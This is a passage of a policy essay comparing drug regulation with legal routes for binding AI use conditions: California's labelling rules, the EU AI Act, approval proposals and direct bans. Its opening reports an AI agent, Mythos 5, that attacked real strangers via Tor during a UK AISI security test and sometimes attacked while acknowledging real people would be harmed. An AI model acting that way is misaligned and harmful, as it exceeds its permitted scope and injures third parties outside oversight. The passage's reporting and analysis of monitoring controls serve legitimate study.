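The closest parallel in medicine is a side effect, in which a properly prescribed drug harms the patient. But isotretinoin has the same effect on a pregnancy whatever the patient was trying to achieve, whereas Mythos attacked strangers to complete its task. Nobody had listed such attacks as a known danger of the test, so AISI hadn't told the agent to leave real people alone. Errors in some task instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its limits, although the agent misbehaved in some runs without those errors too.

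It isn't clear how well the model understood what it was doing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so choosing a different supplier might not have avoided the problem.

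Conditions on the setting and on monitoring can still help. AISI discovered the attack because its security staff noticed traffic through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had already been going on for up to three days. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic already requires Red Team customers to control outgoing network traffic. These controls might contain an agent if the customer applies them to the machine the agent runs on.

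AISI's configuration wasn't commercially available, and its researchers can't yet estimate how often an approved customer would see such behaviour. If it happened, OpenAI's August terms would make the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials, apparently including actions no employee requested. That gives a security firm a strong reason to supervise its agents, but a firm that didn't would learn of the attack too late to stop it.

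## Could legislation make the conditions binding?

Legislation can bind people who never accepted a licence, and in California and the European Union it already does so for a few conditions. These laws mainly constrain companies and put much less pressure on someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Only some of them concern what people use a model for.

### California's rule on hidden labels

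The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires developers of generative AI systems to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems produce, but not in text. The label identifies the developer, the system version and the time of creation.

Because a licensee running the system on its own computers could switch the label off, the Act also made developers require licensees by contract to keep the labelling function. If a developer knew that a licensee had removed the function, the developer had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

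That rule was in force for less than two months. It should have started on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) amended the Act, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August. On 30 September another amendment, Senate Bill 1000, replaced the rule with immediate effect. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the procedure is now as follows:

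1. The developer tells each licensee about its duties under the Act when it grants the licence.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and offering it, including any copies, and to report which it did.
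4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits that it did neither, the developer must report it to California's attorney general.

Under the old rule, the developer ended the licence, but the file stayed on the licensee's disk. Now the matter can reach a public official who can sue. The licensee's duty to repair or stop also comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects model weights. The second step seems to have a gap, though, because a developer that ends the licence without sending a notice apparently doesn't have to report the licensee.

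A bigger weakness is that the amendment requires developers to act only on what they know, and states that they need not monitor or investigate their licensees. An open-weight developer that never looks for altered copies will rarely have to act.

The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can seek $5,000 per violation, but private individuals can't sue. For developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, each day counts as a separate violation, so a violation lasting a year would come to about $1.8 million. That would ruin a hobbyist but be trivial for OpenAI. The clause on daily violations doesn't mention licensees.

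No court is likely to test the 96-hour rule now, because the amendment also ends any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the new version allows. The new procedure is only two months old, so there has hardly been time for a case about it.

The amendment also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. This may include someone who fine-tunes an image model and uploads the result, even if they never saw the original licence.

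From 1 January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer ones that lack the labelling function. This gives the condition a gatekeeper, which most licence terms don't have. It is also easy to check, because an investigator can download the model, make a picture and run it through the developer's free verification tool. But the rule covers a feature of the model, not how people use it, so a fake nude with a correct label complies.

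### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a closer counterpart to a drug label: the intended purpose of each AI system. This is the use that the system's provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If the intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's credit, the provider has to manage the risks, document the system and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

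A deployer is an organisation that uses a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must use the system according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

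The EU AI Act's duty to follow a system's instructions is stricter on paper than American drug law, which lets doctors depart from a medicine's label. But the duty covers only deployers of high-risk systems, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers.

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its provider. If a chain of shops bought an office assistant sold for drafting emails and used it to rank job applicants, the chain would have to carry out the risk management and assessment that the maker never did. In effect, the Act allows off-label use but makes the user take on the manufacturer's duties, whereas a doctor who prescribes off-label doesn't have to run a clinical trial first.

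The original maker is no longer the provider of the chain's system, but it normally has to help the chain comply by supplying documentation, explaining known failures and allowing access for testing. It doesn't have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

Developers may soon have a second incentive to write such a ban. In May, the European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a system's terms, usage policies and sales material count towards its intended purpose. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the guidelines address systems that these documents present as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently excluding high-risk uses. A developer that leaves high-risk uses open might therefore be treated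 as having intended them. This could affect Anthropic and OpenAI, which both allow customers to use their models in hiring if a human reviews the decisions.

Both incentives reward a developer for writing a prohibition, but neither clearly requires the developer to enforce it. The word "consistently" may help, since a regulator could disregard a ban in the usage policy if the company's advertisements promote the forbidden use. The FDA similarly treats promotion as evidence of intended use.

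### Usage policies and the open-source exemption

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that developers build into many different products. Providers of these models must give documentation to companies that want to build on them. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the licence and "the acceptable use policies applicable".

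This is a duty to disclose. It doesn't require a developer to forbid anything, and it doesn't turn a private usage policy into law. Chae and colleagues found that neither Qwen's model cards nor its licences mention Alibaba's usage policy. A duty to disclose could still help with this problem, because a company that has received the policy in its documentation can't easily claim it had no notice of it.

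However, many open-weight developers don't have to provide the documentation. The Act exempts models with a free and open-source licence if the weights and basic information about the model are public, though the developer must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable models have these duties whatever licence they choose. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

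A licence with conditions can lose the exemption. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the licence must let people obtain, use, change and share the model freely. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires large companies above a set threshold to get a separate licence.

Bans on harmful uses are harder to classify. In one paragraph the European Commission (2025) allows almost no restriction beyond crediting the developer and sharing the model on similar terms. A few paragraphs later it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and must not unfairly target particular groups. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the likely results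 are these:

| Licence | Exempt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Probably | They allow use for any purpose |
| Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence | No | It forbids commercial use |
| Llama 4 | No | Very large companies need separate permission from Meta |
| Stable Diffusion's RAIL | Unclear | Each ban would have to be a proportionate safety measure |

A ban on sexual images of children would surely pass, but a broad ban on medical uses might not, because many such uses are harmless. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

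The Act therefore slightly discourages conditions, since a developer can avoid some paperwork by dropping them. But a developer that loses the exemption only has to prepare two sets of documents and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. A developer that cares about misuse is unlikely to give up its conditions to avoid this work. It can also check who its users are before they download the weights and still keep the exemption, as long as the checks are reasonable and don't discriminate, for example by country of origin.

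Under the guidelines, a developer can shift legal duties to another company by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. If that company then builds the model into a product for sale there, it counts as the model's provider and takes on those duties. The exclusion doesn't keep the model out of the EU. Tencent's exclusion of the EU in the HunyuanVideo licence may work this way.

People who adapt a model rarely take on those duties. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original, and LoRA training on a few photographs uses far less than that.

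### What is in force now

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules described above through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the guidelines are now:

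| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
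| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The EU AI Act does not yet require anyone to follow a high-risk system's instructions. For hiring and the other listed uses, this duty was originally due to start in August 2026.

The Commission can already act against the providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that the provider recall the model from the market. A recall would work well for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the provider could remove the official download, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

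### Proposals for drug-style approval

Several authors have proposed that governments approve AI systems before release, as the FDA approves medicines. In an early version of the proposal, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt suggested a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how predictable, explainable and dangerous they are. Most would face light rules, such as disclosure, but the agency could require the riskiest to pass trials before sale. It could also approve an algorithm only for limited uses. For example, it might approve a self-driving system only for motorways. Using the system elsewhere could then be illegal, which would go further than American drug law.

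*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applied the idea to the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. It compared these models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices because the models are new, complex and hard to evaluate. Under its proposal, developers would have to prove to a regulator that a model was safe enough at several points before and after release. The regulator itself would examine the evidence, and independent evaluators would have access to the model.

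The AI Now Institute, an American policy group, was more selective in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It valued the FDA's control over market entry partly because it forces companies to produce information that they wouldn't otherwise collect. But it thought that FDA-style rules fit AI applications better than base models. A regulator can ask whether a tool for detecting tumours works and compare it with radiologists, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a base model to "work".

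In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. Among other options, it considered having the government review licences before developers released the weights. This would be the last chance to set conditions that could affect every copy. But the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting weights at that time. It recommended that the government gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

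Later proposals have focused on testing. In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a government testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. New York's legislature had already passed a bill in June 2025 that prohibited developers from deploying frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to a California law that relies mainly on disclosure.

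These two bills mainly addressed whether a developer may release a model. A REMS also governs what happens after a drug is released, when a pharmacist checks an individual patient. To do the same for AI models, a legislature would have to decide who checks users and what evidence users must show.

### A general-purpose model has no single danger to test for

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task that people will give it, and a list of approved uses would be out of date within weeks. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports a similar problem in the EU, where it can be hard to determine the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and of agents that act by themselves. Dangers can also be hard to list in advance. For example, before AISI's accident with Mythos 5, nobody had listed attacks on strangers among the dangers of the test.

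But a regulator wouldn't need a complete list. iPLEDGE addresses one danger of isotretinoin, harm to a foetus, and leaves the medicine's other side effects to the label and the doctor. An AI regulator could likewise base approval only on a few severe dangers that evaluators already know how to test for, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. It could deal with other problems as they emerged, provided developers had to report them.

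AI Now proposes regulating the application. The maker of a hiring tool knows its purpose, can test it on realistic job applications and can write instructions that an employer can follow. The EU has largely taken this approach with its high-risk rules. But this approach does little about people who use the base model directly, as most people who make abusive images or phishing emails do. Testing base models makes sense for a small number of catastrophic abilities, and approving applications makes sense for decisions about jobs, loans or medical treatment, but neither works very well for harassment.

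### Weights cross borders

If the United States required approval before release, developers elsewhere, such as Alibaba, could still publish their models, and anyone could download the weights from abroad. Medicines also cross borders illegally, but they are physical goods that customs officers can seize.

A country can still make foreign developers comply if they want its customers. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. California's rules similarly depend on whether people in the state can reach the system. These laws have the most power over companies with offices, revenue or business customers in the territory, and little over a developer that has none of these and publishes its weights for free.

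Copies of an open-weight model can't be recalled, which is one of the better arguments for requiring approval before release. A regulator that finds a medicine dangerous can still take it off the market. If comparable weights are already available elsewhere, approval would achieve less, because refusing permission mostly hurts the applicant. Otherwise, even a delay of some months may give defenders useful time, as it did with Mythos.

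### There is no pharmacist

Somebody has to apply approval conditions to individual users, and an AI model usually has no equivalent of the certified pharmacist. For hosted models, a legislature could give that job to the host. Anthropic and OpenAI already verify some users, and a statute could require them to collect evidence for especially dangerous tasks, publish how many violations they find and let a regulator audit the results. The host would still have a financial reason to be lenient, but it could no longer abandon the checks.

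For downloadable models, legislators can put duties on the businesses that people use to find and share them, as California's rule for hosting websites does. A broader law could make sites remove models that lack required safeguards, or make app stores search for undressing apps rather than act only after a city attorney writes to them. Such rules would affect casual users and anyone who wants an audience, but not the man from the first section, who already has the model.

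Such laws would also have drawbacks. A website that risks a fine for hosting the wrong model will probably remove some harmless ones too, and small developers may be unable to afford an approval process designed for large companies. Regulating applications, as AI Now prefers, would avoid part of this problem, because most high-risk applications come from businesses that already have to follow rules.

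### Banning the harmful use directly

Henderson and Lemley prefer a statute against the harmful use itself. Such a statute applies to everyone, whether or not they accepted a licence. Elected representatives make it, and anyone accused of breaking it can defend themselves in court, whereas Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion.

Several legislatures have passed such laws, though they cover different conduct:

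- In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.
- In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one.
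- In the EU, two new prohibitions joined the AI Act's list of banned practices on 2 December 2026, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* reports. AKOS is Slovenia's communications regulator. A company that breaks such a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

If the man makes a nude image from his colleague's photograph and shows nobody, he probably commits no crime under the American law, which covers publishing such images, but he would commit one under the British law. The EU's prohibitions are aimed at AI systems, and the AI Act doesn't impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so his liability there would depend on national criminal law.

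None of these laws makes a private breach easier to discover. But the police can get a warrant to search his computer, which Black Forest Labs can't do, and a criminal conviction is a more serious threat than losing a free licence. The colleague can also complain to the authorities.

Authorities can usually enforce a ban only after someone has been hurt. That may be acceptable for harms that a court can punish and partly repair, but much less so for a biological weapon, where one violation could be catastrophic and the threat of prison may not deter the person responsible. Direct bans also take time to pass, and until then a developer's own conditions may be the only rules. Anthropic could rewrite its rules on fake news sites within months of seeing the problem, while the EU's ban on undressing systems took effect almost a year after X users began using Grok to alter photographs of real people.
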